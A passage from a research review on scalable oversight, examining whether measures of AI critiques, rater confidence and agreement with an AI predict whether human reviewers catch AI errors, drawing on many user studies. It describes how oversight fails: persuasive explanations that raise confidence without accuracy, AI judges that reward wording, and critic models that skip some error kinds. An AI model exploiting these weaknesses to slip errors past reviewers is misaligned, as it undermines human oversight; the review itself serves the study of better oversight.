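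The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, so they evidently thought well of its reviews. But they found more low-severity issues than developers working alone, and no more high-severity ones. With either kind of review, they looked mainly at the places it pointed to. A rater can therefore approve of a critique and focus on what it points to without detecting more of the errors that matter most.

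The experiment was small and used GPT-4. Newer critics may do better on serious defects. *CR-Bench* (2026) tested four AI code reviewers and found that they all caught a larger share of high-severity defects than of milder ones. Testing whether developers would now catch more of these defects too would require another experiment.

In data from everyday use, Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Among outside users, more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. A code change is closer to the true outcome than a positive reaction, but a programmer may also change code in response to a trivial or mistaken comment, and neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer missed. The team also saw fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix. This would be strong evidence if they had reported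 the numbers and compared them with similar code that had no AI review.

Specific criticism can also miss the real problem. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims that each had a known flaw, and they always found something to criticise. A person checked a sample of 100 reviews and found that 44 identified the real flaw, while 56 raised only other concerns. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. Even the AI reviewers that wrote substantial comments raised less than 4% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. In one case, an AI reviewer praised the folder structure in detail although the instruction file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

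A reviewer can also describe the faults it finds well and still miss many others. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 code changes at three effort settings. Of these changes, 55 were wrong even though they passed the usual tests, which gave 495 reviews of wrong changes. When the models rejected a wrong change, they usually named the defect that the failing test checked, but they accepted the wrong change in 290 reviews. Some acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Still, a developer who scored these reviews for specificity would have given credit to many that let a bad change through.

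Some studies assume that a correct critique leads a person to the right verdict. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer's top five findings covered 71.9% of a set of known bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was accepted, and people and AI together would reportedly catch 82.1%. That figure counts the half that people caught plus the 64.2% of the remaining bugs that the AI detected. It would be right only if developers acted on every correct finding and were never distracted by false ones.

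*ACT as Human* (2025) compares ways of finding errors in labels that an AI had given to medical images. Random checks found 85 errors and led to a final accuracy "after human correction" of 78.89%, while the best AI critic found 170 and led to 87.94%. Across all the methods tested, each additional error found raises the final accuracy by the same 0.11 points, as it would if people corrected every flagged error perfectly. The final accuracy therefore measures the same thing as the number of errors found, and the perfect correlation between them is not evidence of how well real people correct errors.

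### Scores that change with the wording

A critique's score may also depend on how well it is written. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared 674 human reviews of machine learning papers with 4,044 AI rewrites that kept the judgments and arguments but changed the wording. People who checked 50 of the pairs said in 94% of their judgments that the two versions would give an author equivalent feedback. An AI judge scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 measures of review quality, all designed to assess content.

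Scores changed significantly on 23 of the 29 measures. A comprehensiveness score rose 0.38 on a five-point scale, and an overall score rose 5.6 points out of 100. Some scores fell, including a measure of analytical depth that dropped 1.2 on a ten-point scale. That measure compares each review with a human one, so the judge may have penalised rewrites for sounding less like the human review.

The other six measures were stable by the researchers' standard, meaning their average change was less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. They mostly recorded concrete things, such as the number of insights or how much of the review discussed methods. A second AI judge gave the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures. Both judges were fairly small models from 2025, and people might react differently to the same rewrites. McAleese and colleagues had similar worries about human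 ratings, and they used inserted bugs partly because style influences preferences.

A developer could therefore raise a critic's comprehensiveness score by polishing only its prose, without the critic mentioning any more faults. Polish may be useful, since a rater has to understand a critique before acting on it, but the score would then be measuring readability, and the developer would need to show that more readable critiques lead to more errors caught. A score can also be stable under rewording and still be a poor proxy. The number of complaints in a critique hardly changes when someone rewords it, but counting complaints rewards critics for inventing them.

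*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) found that AI reviews of conference papers had more explicit arguments and deeper explanations than human reviews, while human reviewers more often pointed out problems with a paper's overall contribution or framing. It notes that a detailed and well-structured review can still miss the weakness that matters most, and cites the randomised study in which AI feedback made human reviews more specific. The feedback clearly improved the proxy, but greater specificity does not show that the reviewers found more of the papers' errors.

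### Judging a critique by the correction it produces

A different approach is to score a critique by the correction it leads to. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this closed-loop evaluation in *RealCritic*. A model reads a question and a proposed answer, writes a critique and then writes a corrected answer. The critique's score depends only on whether the corrected answer is right.

Tang's team first showed the weakness of a simpler method used by an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, which counted a critique as good if it ended with the right verdict on the answer. When people judged the critiques directly, 26% were poor but had the right verdict, and 14.6% were good but had the wrong one. In the full results, the verdict was right for 79% of the good critiques and 86% of the poor ones. The difference may be due to chance, but these results show no sign that critiques people rated highly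 were more likely to have the right verdict.

The closed-loop score combines two rates. If a share w of the proposed answers is wrong, and the model fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, then

score = w × f + (1 − w) × (1 − s).

About half of RealCritic's proposed answers are wrong, so a model that left them all unchanged would score about 50%. A model that fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones would score about 60% and appear useful. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same model would lower accuracy from 90% to 76%. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, just as they need both a rater's detection rate and false alarm rate.

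The six models tested, all from 2024, averaged between 55.1% and 65.6% across eight sets of questions. On school mathematics they scored 85% to 94%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every model scored below 50%, which means the answers got worse after the critiques. When the models criticised their own answers, five of the six made those answers worse on average. Only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved its answers, by 3.3 points. But its unaided score was suspiciously low on some easy questions, so part of that gain may not have come from self-criticism.

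*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that ratings of critiques predict how useful the critiques are. Lan, Zhang and colleagues asked two models to correct answers to mathematics and programming problems using feedback from three sources.

| Source of the feedback | Rated quality of the feedback (out of 10) | Correct after revision by InternLM2-20B | Correct after revision by Llama2-70B |
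|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4, revised by people | 8.00 | 50.5% | 42.3% |

Better-rated feedback led to more correct answers with both models, and the order was the same on other tasks such as translation and summarising. Rated quality was much less useful for predicting the size of the gain. For InternLM2, a rise of more than five points in rated quality led to only three more correct answers per hundred, while the next half point led to forty more. A straight line fitted to the three data points has an R² of about 0.4 for InternLM2 and 0.5 for Llama2, although three data points are far too few to estimate a trial-level R².

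The final jump is probably large because GPT-4 had access to the correct answers when it drafted the best feedback, which may have given the solution away. Across all the models Lan and colleagues tested, a model's own feedback on mathematics and programming led to slightly fewer correct revisions than no feedback (13.0% against 14.4%).

Closed-loop scores can also overstate the value of a critique, because some of the improvement may come from making a second attempt. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained models to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. On one benchmark, a model trained only to write pages scored 36.9, a model that also revised them without a critique scored 40.0, and the full system with critiques scored 41.5. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without a critique. On a second benchmark, the corresponding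 scores were 23.0%, 26.7% and 38.9%, so critiques seemed to matter much more. Measuring the effect of critiques requires a comparison group that revises without them.

### A model's correction and a person's verdict

A rater usually has to decide whether to accept an answer, not to correct it. A critique showing that a program fails when a folder is empty gives the rater good reason to reject the program, but a closed-loop test would score that critique as a failure if no model could fix the program. The test may also credit a useless critique, because a model can ignore it and solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompts and added a check to discourage this, but the same model wrote both the critique and the correction, so the correction may draw on knowledge that the critique never mentions and the rater may not have.

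Meng and colleagues' results suggest that diagnosing faults and helping with repairs are partly separate abilities. They trained one critic only to identify which requirements a web page failed and another only to improve the revised page. The first scored higher on one benchmark (40.5 against 38.0) and the second on the other (34.6% against 33.2%). A developer could therefore choose a critic based on whether raters need a verdict or a repair.

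People may also respond to critiques differently from a correcting model, because they can be tired, impressed by confident prose or reluctant to change their minds. Dong and colleagues' experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own ratings. A closed-loop score is therefore a reasonable proxy when a model will use the critique to revise an answer. It could stand in for a person's verdict only if an experimenter had given the same critiques to raters and a correcting model and found that those that helped the model more also helped the raters more.

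### How well each measure predicts errors caught

Of these measures, whether a critique includes a known bug has the strongest claim to predict error detection in individual cases. A rater who has overlooked a bug is more likely to notice it if the critique describes it, and McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about this measure than about any other. The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when they had no description of a known bug. This disagreement weakens any relation between preference and detection in individual cases. Averaging many comparisons makes a critic's overall preference rate more reliable, but it can't remove a bias that most raters share, such as a liking for polished prose.

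Comparisons between tools mostly relate one measure of critique text to another. McAleese and colleagues plotted several critics by how often their critiques included inserted bugs and how often their critiques of natural errors were comprehensive. Adding the search method generally improved both. But CriticGPT without the search method did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A developer who chose a critic by how often it included inserted bugs could therefore overestimate how well it covers natural ones.

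| Measure | Individual-level association with errors caught | Trial-level association with errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Doubtful, because AI reviewers often raise concerns that miss the real flaw | Unknown |
| Comprehensiveness | Plausible, but AI judges' scores also depend on wording | Unknown |
| Length | Longer critiques mention more real bugs and more false ones | Unknown, and likely to differ for detection and false alarms |
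| Preference | Probably weak, because raters often disagree | Unknown |
| Inclusion of a known bug | Probably strong if raters believe the critique | Unknown for people |
| Closed-loop correction | Untested with human raters | Unknown for people |

Tufano and colleagues come closest to filling the last column, because they measured what developers found with two kinds of review of very different quality. Two kinds are too few to show whether better critiques generally bring larger gains. To test that, researchers would need to score the critiques of many critic models and measure how well raters judge outputs with known errors, with and without each critic. They would also need to include sound outputs to measure how often a persuasive but false critique leads a person to reject something that was right. Most of the critique studies can't show this because they used flawed work or had no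 answer key.

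## Rater confidence and felt thoroughness as proxies

A developer who scores only the text of a critique learns nothing about its reader. One remedy is to ask raters how sure they are, how carefully they checked or how much they trust the tool. These questions are easy to ask and need no answer key. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that many studies of AI explanations relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence. An older survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), gives a reason to be cautious about such ratings, since it found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on tests of whether they did.

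Suppose a rater accepts a program that deletes the wrong files when a folder's name contains a space. The rater's confidence is how likely they think it is that this verdict is right. Trust in the AI is a broader belief about how reliable the system is, and someone who trusts a critic model can still doubt one of its comments. Felt thoroughness is how carefully raters think they checked, whereas observed effort is what a log records, such as minutes spent or tests run. The confidence score that an AI attaches to its own answer is separate from all of these. A rater who ran the program ten times, always on folders without spaces in their names, has made an effort and may well feel thorough and sure of the verdict, but has not tested the case in which the program fails.

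### Confidence that rises without accuracy

A rater is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains that a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is right about 70% of the time.

Suppose a rater gives 100 verdicts and is right in 70 of them. The rater is 60% confident in half the verdicts and 80% confident in the rest, and is right at those rates. A new critic model then raises the rater's confidence in every verdict by 15 percentage points without changing any of the verdicts.

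| Confidence without the tool | Confidence with the tool | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 95% | 40 | 10 |

With the critic model, average confidence rises from 70% to 85%, by the same 15 points for right and wrong verdicts, while accuracy stays at 70%. A developer who compared tools by average confidence would adopt this model even though it doesn't improve accuracy. Confidence can still help to find wrong verdicts, because two thirds of them are among the 50 verdicts that the rater is less sure of, with or without the tool. So confidence can help predict whether an individual verdict is right even when a tool's effect on confidence is no guide to its effect on accuracy.

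*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions after reading an AI's answer. The researchers chose whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. Some answers included an explanation, and some included links to sources. Participants rated their confidence in their own final answer from 1 to 7.

| Added to the AI's answer | Confidence, AI right | Confidence, AI wrong | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
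|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 4.92 | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 73.4% | 31.8% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations and sources each raised confidence by about half a point. But people overcame the AI's mistake slightly less often with an explanation and noticeably more often with sources. A developer who looked only at confidence could not have told which aid helped. Accuracy was low throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the effect sizes may not hold for easier questions.

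### Programmers who missed silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* recorded confidence, felt thoroughness and observed effort in the same people and compared them with the errors those people caught. Thirty-six programmers, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two others the code had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not reveal. For example, a program that totalled members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In the remaining two the failure was visible, because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The programmers had to get the checks to pass before handing over their code, but were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

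The researchers had usable results for 71 of the 72 silent-defect tasks. Programmers fixed the defect in 28 and handed over defective code in 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table compares the tasks in which they fixed the defect with those in which they didn't.

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect left in |
|---|---|---|
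| Confidence, first three tasks (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, last three tasks (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Felt thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Confidence also did not rise when the programmers improved. After three tasks, they saw how their code had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, but their average confidence on these tasks fell from 4.17 to 4.09. Since everyone got the feedback, practice may explain some of the gain. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who measured only confidence would have missed it.

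Counting checks would have missed it too. In both halves of the study, programmers went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of the silent-defect tasks, often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Their checking produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 of the 71 tasks, and in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

Time on task and pauses in typing tracked error detection much better than confidence did, perhaps because people paused to read the code or think about unusual cases. Typing speed, cursor speed, and heart and breathing measurements did not track detection.

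Felt thoroughness was informative mainly when the researchers compared each programmer's ratings across tasks. When programmers felt more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run more tests than usual. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. Programmers who usually gave themselves high ratings did not spend measurably longer or run more tests than those who usually gave low ones. A developer could therefore learn something when a rater's score drops below their usual level, but not from ranking raters by their scores.

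Comparisons between people can be misleading, as eye movements show. Across all the silent-defect tasks, programmers who fixed the defect paused their gaze on fewer points per minute than those who didn't (147 against 167). But among the sixteen programmers with one success and one failure, the same person paused on about seven more points per minute during the success.

Some of the results are fragile because the study had only 36 people. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people alert for a short time, but the second figure comes from six people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with detection ranging from 8% to 75%, and the researchers had planted every defect.

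### Why taking longer need not help

The link between time and detection is an individual-level association, and it could arise in several ways without extra time helping anyone. These results therefore don't establish that raters should spend at least ten minutes on every program.

Catching a defect probably caused some of the extra time, because the clock ran until the programmer handed over the code and so included fixing the defect and testing the fix. The thoroughness ratings have a similar weakness. Programmers gave them after the task, when those who had found a defect had good reason to feel thorough. Skill may also matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Skilled programmers may spend longer because something already looks suspicious to them, and requiring beginners to spend longer would not give them that suspicion.

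The association also disappears in a comparison of the six tasks. Programmers spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task where one in twelve fixed the silent defect, and 6.1 minutes on the task where nine in twelve did.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are short statements that a program's output must satisfy. The programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one, so slower judgments of wrong assertions tended to be more accurate. But adding a comment that explained the assertion slowed programmers by about 11 to 20 seconds without making them more accurate. They may have spent the extra time reading the comment instead of examining the assertion.

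Comments that left out part of what the assertion required also raised average confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. Accuracy was 54.3% with these comments and 62.7% with no comment. That drop could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Overall, the programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident when judging either kind.

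Some delays seem to help. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which well-framed delays made people better at telling good advice from bad. It also describes coloured highlights that slowed readers down, though people kept skimming when there was too little friction and found the task a burden when there was too much.

How raters use their time probably matters more than how much they have. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, when the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. But people chose whether to open the sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

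*Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate the effects of effort and waiting. One group gains access to an AI's features gradually as they work on the task. Another group waits about as long but gains access whether or not they work. A developer could compare raters the same way before imposing a minimum review time.

### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

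Even a lot of real checking can make raters more confident in a wrong answer. In the second study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and estimated again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right (its actual accuracy was 75%). They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes without AI and gave a final estimate. Half of them also had a list of AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

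After their research, participants believed the AI's answer more strongly, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Belief increased less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the size of the increase gave some indication of whether the answer was correct. But a rater who becomes more convinced of a wrong answer is less likely to reject it. Final accuracy was 74% without the research suggestions and 73% with them, about what participants would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

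Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An AI's answer usually contains several claims, and most of them can be true even when the conclusion is false. A rater may become more confident with each true claim they confirm, without checking the claim on which the conclusion depends. A rater could come to believe a false critique in the same way, after confirming that it quotes the code and describes the programming language accurately.

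This may not be the whole explanation, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which online sources are misleading or hard for a layperson to follow. Testing this would require comparing people who had seen the AI's answer with people who researched the same questions without it. Recchia's team recruited ten people who saw no AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time, but the group was too small to settle the question. In the team's other study, people questioned the AI directly, and their belief in its wrong answers also increased.

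### Trust and preference in real decisions

Researchers studying AI explanations have long asked people which explanations they trust and prefer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether these answers predict how well people decide. Participants saw photographs of meals, with advice from a simulated AI on whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right three quarters of the time and explained its advice by showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognised.

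In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide, a task researchers often use as a convenient substitute for real decisions. In another, people made their own decisions about meals, and 65 of them saw two kinds of explanation.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
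| Correct own decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct own decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but caught the AI's errors more often with the similar meals. A developer who followed their preference would have chosen the worse explanation for error detection. People in the prediction task preferred the similar meals, but were equally accurate with both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

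The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision from it, but when making their own decisions they can skip the explanation and follow the advice. When the researchers asked eleven other people to think aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. Results from raters who think aloud may therefore not apply to raters who work in silence.

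Higher trust did accompany better performance in one comparison. People who saw any explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%).

Results with language models are similarly mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people exam problems that were too hard for most of them, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The study compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation. Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer were most often rated helpful (83% of responses), and participants who saw them accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer came second for helpfulness (72%), but participants who saw them accepted only 47% of the wrong answers. People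 who saw no explanation accepted 54%. Each acceptance rate comes from just 25 people judging four wrong answers each, so chance could account for much of the difference.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of confidence and accuracy changing separately. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with no improvement in accuracy.

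The same team found an exception with logic questions from a law school entrance test. Students who saw an explanation written by a language model gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. They were also the most accurate, at 72.5%, and corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 48.5% and 27.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to use when the problem is written too. The AI models also differed between the two tasks, so the type of problem may not be the reason. Each group had only 20 students, and the differences in trust could be due to chance. Still, a developer who picked the best-rated tool here would also have picked the best one for catching errors.

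### Using confidence to direct scrutiny

The best argument for collecting confidence ratings is that they can help identify which verdicts to recheck. In the example of 100 verdicts, a second rater who rechecked the 50 the first was less sure of would see 20 of the 30 wrong ones. A random 50 would include about 15.

Confidence often carries a little information about correctness. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) asked people to recall whether they or an AI had produced certain ideas and texts, and found that confidence weakly but reliably predicted whether they were correct. For ideas, the correlation was about 0.23 when people had worked either entirely with AI or entirely without it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident when the AI's advice was correct than when it was wrong, but only by about 0.14 points on a seven-point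 scale.

To decide which verdicts to recheck, the developer needs to know how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which an AUC can measure. Good calibration does not guarantee this separation. A rater who is 70% sure of every verdict and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence gives no clue about which verdicts are wrong. Confidence ratings can still be useful when a rater is far too confident in general, if the rater is less confident when wrong. For missed errors, the AUC should compare the flawed outputs that raters accepted with the sound outputs that they accepted. In *Looks Fine to Me*, rechecking every program with a confidence rating of 3 or below would have covered only nine of the 43 defective programs that people handed over.

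Raters also have to rate their confidence in each verdict separately. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people tried to spot deepfake videos but rated their confidence only once per collection, so their ratings could not show which judgments were doubtful. Confidence was related to performance on one collection but not on the other. A developer should therefore test whether confidence is related to performance on the kind of output that raters will review.

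The test should also include the oversight tool, because AI help can change how confidence relates to performance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that, among people who asked for an AI's advice, the more self-confident gave less complete answers. It found no such relation among people who declined the advice. Participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

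A tool can also make a fixed cut-off ineffective. Suppose the developer rechecks every verdict with confidence below 70%. In the example, this rule covers 50 verdicts before the critic model is introduced and none afterwards, although the same verdicts are wrong. Rechecking the least confident half of the verdicts would avoid the problem.

Unwarranted confidence also affects whether raters accept an AI's answer. When students in the three-stage puzzle experiment disagreed with the AI, those least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those most sure switched 36% of the time. Keeping their own answer helps when the rater is right and the AI is wrong, but confident raters also ignore good critiques. Most of the missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were among high-confidence verdicts, so a developer who uses confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck should also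 recheck a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

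## Overall accuracy and agreement with the AI as proxies

A developer who has outputs with known answers can measure raters' accuracy directly instead of asking how confident they feel. But a rater can score well just by agreeing with an AI that is usually right.

Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 75 right. Raters accept or reject each answer, and rejecting one means choosing the other option.

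| Rater | Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | Right answers rejected (of 75) | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Rejects some answers | 10 | 10 | 75% | 80% |
| Rejects many answers | 18 | 23 | 70% | 59% |

The rater who rejects many answers catches the most errors but has the lowest accuracy. A developer who ranked raters by agreement with the AI would give the top rank to the one who catches no errors.

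If the AI is right with probability a, then

rater's accuracy − AI's accuracy = (1 − a) × detection rate − a × false alarm rate.

The first term is the share of answers that the rater corrects, and the second is the share that the rater changes from right to wrong. When a is 0.75, right answers outnumber wrong ones three to one, so a rater is more accurate than the AI only if their detection rate is more than three times their false alarm rate.

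### Following the AI more often

Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

The way the interface presented the advice changed how often people followed it. With one version, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Appropriate responses therefore rose from about 62% to 67% of trials, even though people caught fewer errors. Their ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changed (d′ rose from about 0.3 to 0.4).

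*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This definition counts raters as over-relying even when they would have made the same mistake alone. To show that the AI caused the mistake, an experimenter has to compare raters with and without the AI, or record each rater's answer before they see the advice. Where *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has initial answers, it counts only the cases in which a person first disagreed with the AI, and reports separately how often people switched to correct and to incorrect advice. A simple agreement rate also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

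*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows that overall accuracy can rise even when physicians abandon some correct answers after seeing wrong advice. With a language model's help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time. Physicians adopted 77% of correct advice with a supporting citation and 34% of correct advice without one, but they resisted only 35% of wrong advice with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The answers with citations were not the same as those without, so the citations may not explain all of the difference in these rates.

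It can be reasonable to accept some over-reliance on a useful tool. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases with an AI that was more accurate than they were on every requirement. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its wrong advice.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

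In the first of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, questioned an early ChatGPT model (GPT-3.5) and then answered again. They could not search the web. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

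Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers, which were 75% accurate. A developer who looked only at the rise in participants' accuracy would miss this and think that the conversations had worked well.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly, an apparent detection rate of 37.5%. Recchia's team read those 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had argued for the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant had made a lucky slip, already known the answer, consulted an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer from several replies. Participants therefore caught about 21% of the model's wrong answers by questioning it, little more than half the apparent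 rate.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no corresponding drop in accuracy when it was right. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Such a benefit could easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

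The group that had not seen both arguments also had a better Brier score, which measures how far people's probability estimates are from the truth (0.329 against 0.376, where lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that these participants sided more strongly with a model that was usually right. A developer who chose between the versions by Brier score would have dropped the one with both arguments, even though it seemed to help people catch errors.

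In a newer paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hearing only one side did not help. People who heard one expert argue for one answer were right 51.25% of the time before the argument and 48.75% afterwards. Those who heard a debate improved, but they started from a lower accuracy.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants chatted with an Anthropic model of the time while answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about short stories that participants had only five minutes to read.

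| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model clearly beat both people alone and the model alone. But only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did far better unaided than the others. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which raters in real oversight would not.

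Recchia's team reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had exposed the model's errors, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

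A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses the rest. With four options, that person would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If the person instead accepts the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76, or 76%.

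The participants' actual score was 75.4%. The close match is probably partly luck, since the model may have been less accurate on the questions that people didn't know. But the calculation shows that people and a model together can score higher than either alone without anyone examining the model's reasoning. People still override some of the model's wrong answers, but only when they already know the right one. This advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

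The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used, and participants did report cross-examining the model. On the story questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. People could check answers to those questions without prior knowledge by asking the model for a quotation and looking for it in the text.

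### Routing sentences by the AI's confidence

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues used a similar division of labour, but the AI's confidence determined who decided. Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict.

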